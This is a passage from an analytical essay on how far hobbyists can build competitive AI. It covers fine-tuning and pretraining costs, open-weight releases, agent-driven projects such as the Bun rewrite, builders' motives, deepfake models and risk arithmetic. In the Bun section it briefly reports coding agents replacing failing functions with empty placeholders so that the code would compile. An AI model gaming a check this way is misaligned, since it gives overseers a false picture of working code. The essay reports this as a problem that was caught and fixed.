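| OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at mathematics but did much worse on science. The mathematics test, AIME, has only 30 problems, so the model's 12-point lead is about four problems.

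The "Wait" trick contributed less than it might seem. It raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems, and the gains stopped after about six repetitions. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that longer reasoning appeared to help largely because the shorter answers had been cut off, which lowers the score, rather than because extending answers helped.

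The $21 covers one successful training run. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples for comparison, which took 394 GPU-hours and cost about $1,200. They had to pay for Gemini's answers and for a third company's model to grade attempts at the questions. The work also took ten researchers from two universities, a research institute and a company.

By far the largest omission is the cost of pretraining Qwen. At $3 an hour, an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a well-run project, provides about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which would cost $3.3 million at that rate. The version used for s1 has more than twice as many parameters and presumably cost more. The fine-tuning therefore probably cost less than 1/150,000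 as much as the pretraining.

Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining and that their examples only brought this ability out. Training on all 59,000 examples worked no better overall than training on the selected 1,000, which supports this view. The selection mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples scored only 36.7% on AIME.

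Companies gave away better models than s1. Nine days before s1 came out, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, that scored 72.6% on AIME. By July 2025, the Korean company LG had released a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, more than 14 points above s1. Sky-T1, a low-cost project like s1, scored 43.3% on AIME, while the Alibaba reasoning model that supplied its 17,000 training examples scored 50%.

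A hobbyist who wants a good reasoning model is better off downloading one. Fine-tuning is more useful for a task that no large developer has trained for, such as the clinic's drug names. A gaming card can't fully fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, because training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or over 500 GB for a model this size. The hobbyist can rent larger chips for an hour or use a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

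### Building on commercial models

One person can also get better results from the best commercial models than their developers do, at least on a particular test. In the best example, Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (Land, 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

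When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, announced the result in February 2026, it was the highest verified score:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, highest setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |

Land used existing models rather than training one. The system sends each puzzle to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 up to 29 times. Some requests present the grids as text, some as an image, and others ask for a program that carries out the rule. If the first eight answers largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then receive all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and each selects the two answers it rates most likely to be right.

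Reading the reasoning helps when most of the answers share the same mistake. On one puzzle, 12 answers gave the same wrong grid and eight gave another. Only one answer was correct, and the judges picked it.

However, most of the system's success probably came from asking the models many times in different ways. In Land's own run on a public set of puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Taking the most common answers would have solved 120, and choosing perfectly among the models' answers would have solved 144.

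The public run covered 120 puzzles and cost about $2,400. Land estimates that testing each part of the system properly would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the paper mostly analyses a single run. Like the imaginary Watson developer with one server, Land could afford to run the system but not to experiment much.

Relying on commercial models brings other problems. In the public run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. For the official test, a privacy setting prevented GPT-5.2 from running and correcting its own programs. The companies can also raise their prices or withdraw a model.

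Models released after the system's submission in December 2025 soon narrowed Land's lead at a fraction of the cost. Land expects the advantage of any fixed system of this kind to shrink as the underlying models improve. A leading developer can also use the same method with its own newest model, without paying retail prices.

Land shows that an individual with a good idea and a few thousand dollars can briefly lead on a well-defined problem. But cheap home hardware contributed little, because the models ran in companies' data centres.

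### What $10,000 buys from scratch

Pretraining is the only one of these activities that doesn't depend on somebody else's model, but it is also where an individual is furthest behind. Matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, costs $48.

At 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, $10,000 buys 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a tenth of what the Chinese company Baichuan used in 2023 to train Baichuan-7B, which has an ECI score of 90. GPT-4, released the same year, scored 126.

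Training methods have improved since 2023, so a hobbyist can now train a better model for the same money. If the compute needed has fallen threefold each year, $10,000 now buys the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10²³ operations with mid-2023 methods. Meta used about that much to train Llama 2-13B, which scores 105. If the compute needed has fallen only 1.9-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, the hobbyist's model would be slightly worse than Baichuan-7B.

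Even the better result is about 40 points below Qwen 3.5 Flash. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart.

Training a useful model small enough to run at home takes far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that a hobbyist can run for the price of a gaming card. That much compute would cost about $1.1 million at the same rental price, not counting staff or experiments.

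This is why the lags differ so much. A hobbyist who downloads a model is months behind the leaders, while one who trains from scratch with $10,000 is 5 to 13 years behind, by the estimates in the previous section. Cheaper hardware directly shortens the lag for those who train from scratch. It helps those who download mainly by letting a larger model fit on a home machine, and only if a developer chooses to release one.

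### What if developers stop releasing weights?

In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted that any new capability of the leading models would probably be widely available in less than a year. That prediction depends on companies continuing to give models away.

If labs all stopped releasing open-weight models, people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but those would fall steadily further behind the leading models. At the threefold rate, it would take about six and a half years before $10,000 could train a model as good as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026. Hobbyists could improve the old models by fine-tuning them, but if Muennighoff and colleagues are right, this mostly brings out abilities the models gained in pretraining.

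Some developers withheld the weights of important models in 2026. Meta, whose Llama models were open-weight, released Muse Spark in April only as a paid or hosted service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus, as it had with its largest model in 2025.

Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, about two months behind the best models. The top open-weight model that month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, about five months behind. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the lag for open-weight models could have more than halved, although the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the difference between the two scores.

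Still, companies kept releasing open models in the first half of 2026. Besides Kimi K2.6, Z.ai released GLM-5 and Google released Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090. Companies can also give away a weaker model while selling their best one, as OpenAI did when it released its gpt-oss models two days before the closed GPT-5. If more companies do this, hobbyists will still get new models, but the companies will decide how far those models lag behind their best ones.

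One well-funded developer would be enough to keep new open-weight models coming. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $12 million at the rental price used above. Experiments and staff would add a good deal to that, but many companies and governments, and some wealthy individuals, could afford it.

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that it used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The compute needed to reach a given capability usually falls threefold a year, so an elevenfold reduction should have taken over two years. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have found unusually good methods, tuned the model to the benchmarks, or relied on distillation, which means training on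 another model's outputs. If distillation explains much of the reduction, leading developers could slow down open-weight developers, and the hobbyists who rely on them, by restricting access to leading models.

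## Can AI agents stand in for the staff a hobbyist cannot hire?

AI agents can already do much of the programming on a well-specified project, but they don't yet replace the people who choose the problem and judge the results. Cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of hiring staff. But if an agent does an engineer's work, the hobbyist pays for inference instead of a salary, and the price of the inference needed to reach a given test score has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

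Suppose a project needs *W* person-years of work and agents can do a share *f* of it. A person-year costs *w* in pay, and having agents do the same work costs *a*. The labour then costs

(1 − *f*) × *W* × *w* + *f* × *W* × *a*

Cheaper inference reduces only *a*. Hobbyists don't pay themselves, so their *w* is zero, but they still have to put in (1 − *f*) × *W* years of their own time.

### A million lines of code in 11 days

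The strongest evidence for agents comes from Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The work took 11 days, with one engineer in charge:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate each pattern in the code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
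2. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. He ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.
4. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed.

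At the prices Anthropic charges outside customers, the model usage would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the same work. At the $200,000 per person-year used for Watson, they would have cost $600,000. The agents would therefore have cost a little over a quarter as much, or $55,000 for each person-year they replaced. If the price of this kind of work also falls five- to tenfold a year, the same job will cost $10,000 in less than two years.

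Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released, and he presumably didn't pay the retail price. Anthropic reports that individual developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, so Bun was not the only case, but those developers also worked for Anthropic.

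The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests that made over a million checks on each platform. Sumner had written the first version himself in a year, before language models could help, so he knew the code thoroughly and could notice when the process went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject these workarounds. The finished translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

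A hobbyist couldn't easily do this on a home computer. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output. A gaming card running a 32-billion-parameter model at about 53 tokens a second, one answer at a time, would take five months to produce that much. The model also might well not be good enough.

### Experiments while the owner sleeps

People without Sumner's access have used agents for smaller projects. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent experiment on a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result has improved (Karpathy, 2026). It keeps or discards the change accordingly, then starts again. The user writes the instructions in plain English and needs only one GPU.

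Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Together, the improvements made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train. Only one experiment in 35 led to an improvement, but such a low success rate matters little when a program does the tedious work instead of a person.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes another session that ran for 10.5 hours on a single H100 and improved the model's score by 2.82%. At $3 an hour, renting the chip for that long costs about $32, not counting the cost of using the agent. One of the improvements corrected an oversight in nanochat that skilled developers had missed for months.

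Hobbyists can also run research agents at home. Nekkalapu (2026) reports in *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!* that the agent ran more than 40 experiments in one night. The New Guard, a small website and a weak source, describes an agent that ran 127 experiments on a laptop with a third of the memory Karpathy's program expects. Partway through, that agent found that its own analysis was statistically meaningless, then made a change that helped more than the previous 60 experiments combined.

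Moravec thought a small group would fail because it couldn't get through enough trial and error. Agents weaken that objection for experiments that take five minutes and produce a score automatically. They weaken it less for experiments on large models, because the hobbyist still has to pay for the training.

### Research without an automatic score

Many research questions have no score that an agent can try to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions, each taken from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who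 wrote the papers could also judge the agents' results in detail.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, internet access, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for GPUs. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But when early results were disappointing, the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and stuck with less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

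Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. This agent also made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for a proper test of the best one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, they had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors, but the agents turned out to be better engineers than expected.

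The results are more encouraging for a hobbyist working alone than the scores indicate, because the agents had almost no human guidance. A hobbyist could read the first bad review and tell them to try something else. Each project cost about $1,000 to $1,200 in model usage, which many hobbyists could afford. But the hobbyist would have to recognise a bad experiment, and the people who did so here had spent months on the same question.

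### Much more code, slightly more software

Agents speed up a whole project only if the remaining steps can keep up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, made by developers who started using AI tools with the number made by similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work independently.

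The gains were smaller for finished products than for new projects. The developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps on four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They explain this by how poorly AI effort replaces human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra amounts of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. To see what this means, we can use a standard formula from economics and assume that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally:

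output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. Increasing *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays the same raises output by 24%, and increasing *A* without limit raises it by only 26%. The exact percentages depend on our assumption of equal weights, but with an elasticity this low, the human part of the work soon limits output.

GitHub's users include both employees and people working alone, so this is better evidence about hobbyists than a study of one company would be. But downloads are a poor measure of a hobbyist's success. Someone who builds a program for their own use doesn't need anyone else to install it, and people have limited time for new apps, however good they are.

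Code review is one of the human steps that can delay a release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they join the shared code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

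The company coped by letting more changes through without human review. The share that at least one person had checked fell from 89% to 68%, and because the total also grew, about nine times as many changes went in without a human check. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the total, so quality didn't obviously collapse.

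A person working alone has no colleagues to help check the agents' work. They can read all of it, which limits how much the agents can usefully produce, or rely on tests and other agents, as Sumner largely did. Beginners may find this checking hardest. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, among about 160,000 developers, the less experienced used AI most, but only the experienced became more productive. The data run to the end of 2024, before agents were widely used, so this difference may have changed.

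Measuring the effect of AI on individual programmers has also become harder. METR reported in February 2026 that its latest experiment gave unreliable results, partly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than before. The developers who refused may well be those who benefit most from AI, so the experiment probably underestimates the gain.

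### Watson with agents

Building Watson took 60 to 100 person-years, or $12 to $20 million in staff costs. The table shows what would remain if agents could do half or nine-tenths of that work at Bun's rate of $55,000 per person-year. The table's total includes $3.1 million for the servers.

| Work done by agents | Person-years left | Staff cost | Agent usage | Total | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
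| None | 60–100 | $12–20 million | $0 | $15–23 million | 13–21% |
| Half | 30–50 | $6–10 million | $1.7–2.8 million | $11–16 million | 37–44% |
| Nine-tenths | 6–10 | $1.2–2 million | $3–5 million | $7–10 million | 80–84% |

If agents did nine-tenths of the work, computing would make up about four-fifths of the cost. Hardware would then be the main barrier even for a project like Watson, as in step 2 of the argument. But Bun's rate is probably too low for research, because researchers have to pay for ideas that fail, while Sumner's agents were translating a program that already worked.

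Agents would at first raise a hobbyist's costs, because using them costs $3 to $5 million. If that cost fell five- to tenfold a year, it would reach $30,000 to $50,000 in two to three years. Cheaper agents would not shorten the 6 to 10 years of human work, however. To finish in one year, a single person would need agents to do 98 to 99% of the work.

A person would still have to decide what to work on. The Watson team left the *Ivanhoe* problem alone because such clues were rare, which saved effort that an agent might have spent on a perfect solution. Someone would also have to decide which sources to trust, whether a half-point improvement was real, and when to give up on a method.

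Watson did suit agents in one way, because a program can score its answers automatically. An agent could therefore write and test new evidence scorers, much as autoresearch tests changes to a language model. But a hobbyist with one server could run only 40 full tests a year. If one in 35 worked, as in Karpathy's two-day run, that would give about one improvement a year. The team's 90 servers could run 3,600 tests a year and find about 100 improvements. The comparison is rough, but it shows how a hobbyist with plenty of agents could still have too little compute for experiments.

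### The leaders have agents too

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. The company also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work entirely without people in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

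These are Anthropic's own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public information about this kind of automation depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer. The number of agents also measures how much work Anthropic attempts, not how much succeeds.

Still, a hobbyist can't afford anywhere near that many agents. If all 64 of Sumner's agents had run for the full 11 days, each would have cost about $10 an hour. At that price, $10,000 would run one agent for about six weeks. Running 30,000 all year would cost an outside customer $2.6 billion. Anthropic would have over 250,000 times as many agent-hours as a hobbyist who spends $10,000 a year.

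AI agents can make a hobbyist far more capable and still leave them further behind large companies. Suppose one agent does as much work as one person. A hobbyist who adds ten agents can do 11 times as much as before. A company with 1,000 researchers that adds 30,000 agents can do 31 times as much, so its output grows from 1,000 times the hobbyist's to about 2,800 times. This is the performance effect applied to labour instead of training.

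The company might gain much less than this, because human judgement limits its agents too. If an elasticity as low as 0.25 applies to its research, most of the 30,000 agents add little, and its lead depends mainly on its 1,000 researchers. If agents learn to judge results themselves, that limit disappears for everybody, and the hobbyist can attempt projects that used to need a whole team. But whoever can pay for the most agents then has the largest lead.

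The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises a scenario from Anthropic in which AI does much of its own development while people still set the direction. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000. If individuals gained in the same proportion, one person could do the work of 1,000, far more than the Watson team had. The 100-person company would still be 100 times ahead, and the individual would have to pay for roughly a thousand workers' worth of agents.

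Leading developers also decide which agents outsiders can use. Sumner worked with Claude Fable 5 before its release, but Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test it on AI research because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities there. A hobbyist who wants agents to help build AI may therefore have to use a weaker commercial model or an open-weight model that is months behind.

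## Do hobbyists build AI for different reasons than companies, and does it matter?

Hobbyists and paid developers give many of the same reasons for their work. Hobbyists more often want to learn or to have a tool for themselves, while paid developers more often need the software for their jobs. These differences seem too small to change what people use advanced AI for. The number of builders may matter more than their typical motives, because one careless or malicious person is enough to cause some harms. But extra builders increase the risk of a particular harm only if they can cause it.

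### Why people write software for free

Nobody seems to have surveyed large numbers of AI hobbyists about their motives. The best substitute is research on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and change. Volunteers and employees often work on the same project, so researchers can compare them directly.

For *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, then a popular site for sharing code. In the survey, conducted in 2001 and 2002, each developer chose up to three reasons for contributing. About 40% counted as paid, because they received money for the work or because their supervisors knew they did it during working hours.

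| Reason for contributing | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 46% | 43% |
| To improve programming skills | 46% | 33% |
| Needs the software outside work | 37% | 19% |
| Believes that source code should be open | 35% | 31% |
| Feels an obligation to give something back | 30% | 27% |
| Needs the software for work | 19% | 56% |
| To enhance professional status | 14% | 23% |
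| To gain a reputation among open-source developers | 12% | 10% |

Only the differences in skills, professional status and the two kinds of need were statistically significant. Paid contributors spent 10.3 hours a week on the project, compared with 5.7 for volunteers, but the two groups found the work about equally creative.

Motives varied much more within the sample than between volunteers and employees. When Lakhani and Wolf grouped the respondents by their answers, 29% mainly wanted to learn and be stimulated, 27% needed the software outside work and 25% needed it at work. The remaining 19% mostly felt they owed something to other developers or believed that code should be open. According to step 4 of the cheap-hardware argument, individuals will bring new motives, but this community already had a wide mix of motives, and companies were paying for part of its work.

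We can learn little from the survey about people who work alone. Lakhani and Wolf left out single-developer projects to avoid "pet" projects, the kind most like a hobbyist's.

Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 contributors many of the same questions in 2020, 61% of them unpaid. This time, people could agree with any number of the 21 statements. Learning came first, with 93% agreeing, and an average of 91% agreed with the statements about fun. Career opportunities motivated 67%, and pay only 28%.

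The change of format makes these percentages much higher than the earlier ones, so Gerosa and colleagues compared rankings instead. On the questions common to both surveys, reputation rose from tenth to fifth. Needing the software for work fell from third to seventh, and needing it for other purposes fell from fourth to ninth. But nearly half of the respondents reached the survey through a link on Twitter, so part of the change may come from who saw it.

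People's reasons also change over time. In open-ended answers, 29% of Gerosa and colleagues' respondents said they had started because they needed the software, but only 22% gave this as a reason to continue. The share citing fun rose from 9% to 19%. An earlier study of two communities, *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms in Open Source Software*, found that most participants left once their needs were met. Surveys of current contributors therefore underrepresent people who stop once they have what they wanted.

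### How much do stated motives tell us?

The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Before Gerosa and colleagues showed people the list of statements, only 19% mentioned fun as a reason to continue, and only 23% mentioned learning. Both figures rose above 90% when people only had to agree with a statement. Nearly all contributors seem to enjoy the work, but enjoyment may not be what keeps them doing it.

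Stated motives also predict people's plans better than their work. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined results from 41 studies of open-source software and similar voluntary projects. Every motive they examined was at least as closely related to people's intention to keep contributing as to their actual effort. The gap was larger for enjoyment, community and altruism than for money, career and reputation. This may be because volunteers have to find time outside work, or because people exaggerate motives that make them look good.

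Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign that money drove out enjoyment. They also found that enjoyment, community and altruism were no more closely related to effort than the other group of motives. Someone who starts earning money from a hobby may therefore keep doing it for much the same reasons as before.

Companies describe their motives selectively too. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) identified 45 projects working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Most belonged to companies or universities. Academic projects tended to give their goal as advancing knowledge, and corporate ones as benefiting humanity. Most corporate projects did not mention profit, though Baum presumed it was a goal for many of them.

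*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects, including many that the first survey had missed, so the increase in the count doesn't show how fast the field grew. Both surveys relied on published information, which makes a company with a press office easier to find than a person working at home without a website. The surveys therefore don't show how many hobbyists were trying to build AGI.

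### What people who publish models say

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. The projects belonged to companies, research institutes, a national library and volunteer communities. The developers wanted to give more people access to AI, support neglected languages, make research reproducible, gain recognition and compete with larger companies.

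A single project often had several of these motives. SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, built a language model called Typhoon. One of its developers said the main aim was a model useful to all Thai people, but the company also hoped to help Thailand catch up with large technology companies. Another developer pointed out that if a company keeps its model private, nobody will know how good it is. Meta gave a more clearly commercial reason for releasing Llama. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said wider use would help make Llama better.

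Linåker and colleagues chose projects beyond the hobby level, so their interviews show that institutions have varied motives but not whether hobbyists' motives differ. They also cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, account for 99% of downloads. Thousands of hobbyists could therefore upload models for unusual reasons and have very little influence on the models most people use.

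### EleutherAI, from volunteers to an institute

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a volunteer group of hobbyists on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power for its largest early models. By February 2022, the group had released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in 2023. According to Linåker and colleagues, its core team now makes the final decisions about its two main software libraries, because dozens of users rely on one and thousands on the other. Volunteers can still suggest and lead projects, especially when the staff are too busy. One of its developers said that, unlike a company, the institute had no need to make others dependent on its products.

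EleutherAI kept the goal of giving outsiders a large model they could study, which few companies shared at the time. This gives step 4 some support. But the volunteers got started with donated computing power, not with hardware they could afford to buy themselves. Their success also led them to form an institution with staff and funders, so EleutherAI no longer fits the definition of a hobbyist project.

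### Deepfake models as a hobby

Image models are much easier to adapt at home, and some people have used them to harm others. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for downloadable models that produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

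Four-fifths of these models were LoRAs, small sets of added parameters that adapt an existing model. Some creators had trained them on as few as 20 photographs of a person. One online guide claimed that training takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the same amount as an RTX 4090. Individuals can therefore train a LoRA on a gaming PC, provided a company has already released a general image model.

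Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,080 deepfake models in more detail and found that 96% depicted women. They found no sign that anyone depicted had given consent. Some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures, including a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Only a few models had openly sexual tags such as "nude", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and descriptions often hinted at sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not say how many people used the models to make sexual images.

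Money doesn't seem to explain most of this activity. Tips for these models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Creators may have earned more in other ways, such as through Civitai's bounties, which are rewards users offer for work they want done. Most of the bounties examined in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) asked for LoRAs. Approval from other users may also encourage people to share. On the anonymous message board 4chan, 89.7% of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026).

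These motives resemble those that open-source programmers describe, such as sharing their work and pleasing other members of a community. Surveying Civitai's creators about fun, learning and recognition might therefore produce much the same answers as the surveys above, and it would not reveal the harm to the women depicted.

A small minority can also produce a large share of the harm. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 users. Half of these users had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975.

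The kinds of models shared on a website may depend as much on the website as on the people who use it. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample of more than 15,000 image models, 18% of those on Civitai depicted identifiable people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face banned content showing people without their consent, while Civitai mainly restricted sexualised images on the site itself. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample included only LoRAs from Civitai but LoRAs and other kinds of model from Hugging Face.

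Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of such resources on 4chan then rose in July and August, which may mean some users had moved there. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) also found that models shared on 4chan were difficult to remove from the internet permanently.

### Why rare motives matter more with more people

Serious harm may come from very unusual people, whom surveys can easily miss. If one hobbyist in 10,000 wants to cause a disaster, a survey of 242 hobbyists would have only a 2.4% chance of including such a person, who probably wouldn't admit it. We therefore can't conclude from reassuring survey answers that a large group is safe.

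The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose there are *n* builders, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a given harm. The probability that none of them causes it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Builders able to cause the harm | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
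| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The builders' motives and competence are the same in every row. When one person can cause a harm alone, the number of builders can matter far more than whether the average builder is slightly more or less responsible than a company.

This result depends on the builders' risks being independent, however. Suppose that all 10,000 builders adapt the same open-weight model, and that the only danger is a hidden fault, which the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing. Each builder faces the same risk as before, but the chance that anyone causes harm is only 0.01%, because either all the copies have the fault or none does. If the builders used 20 different models, each with the same independent chance of a fault, the figure would be 0.2%. But a fault in a shared model could affect thousands of builders at once. The average number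 of harmful builders is one in each case, so sharing a model reduces the risk only if the first disaster is much worse than later ones.

Uncertainty about *p* also affects the overall risk. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the harm is impossible and a 50% chance that each builder has a 1 in 5,000 probability of causing it. The average *p* is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 builders causes the harm falls from 63% to 43%.

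The formula also counts only builders able to cause the harm. If causing it takes a model that only ten leading developers have, the risk stays at 0.1% however many hobbyists there are. Once people can download an equally capable model, the number able to cause the harm could rise from ten to thousands. Most of them wouldn't need to build anything, because one capable person can share a model with everyone else. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged more than 400 downloads each.

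Builders also don't all pose the same risk. Each company might have a 1% chance of causing a harm because its systems are more powerful, while each hobbyist has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least one of five companies causes the harm would then be 4.9%, about the same as for 500 hobbyists. So a few large developers can be more dangerous than hundreds of hobbyists, but less dangerous than tens of thousands.

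### When well-meaning people act alone

Even if every builder means well, having more of them can make a harmful decision more likely. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can take a step alone, such as publishing a powerful model, and each person estimates whether that step would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly judge that it would be harmful, one person who overestimates the benefits can still go ahead.

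For example, suppose that the true value of publishing a model is −1, meaning one unit of net harm. Each person estimates this value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes if their estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that someone publishes is 58% with five people, 82% with ten and 97% with 20. Nobody in this example is careless or selfish, and the larger groups' estimates are just as accurate on average.

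Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give more weight to what the others think, for instance by discussing the decision or accepting a majority vote. If the five people voted, a majority would wrongly favour publishing only about 3% of the time. Five companies could try to agree to this, though competition would make it harder. Ten thousand hobbyists who don't know one another have no practical way to hold a vote, and any one of them could ignore the result.

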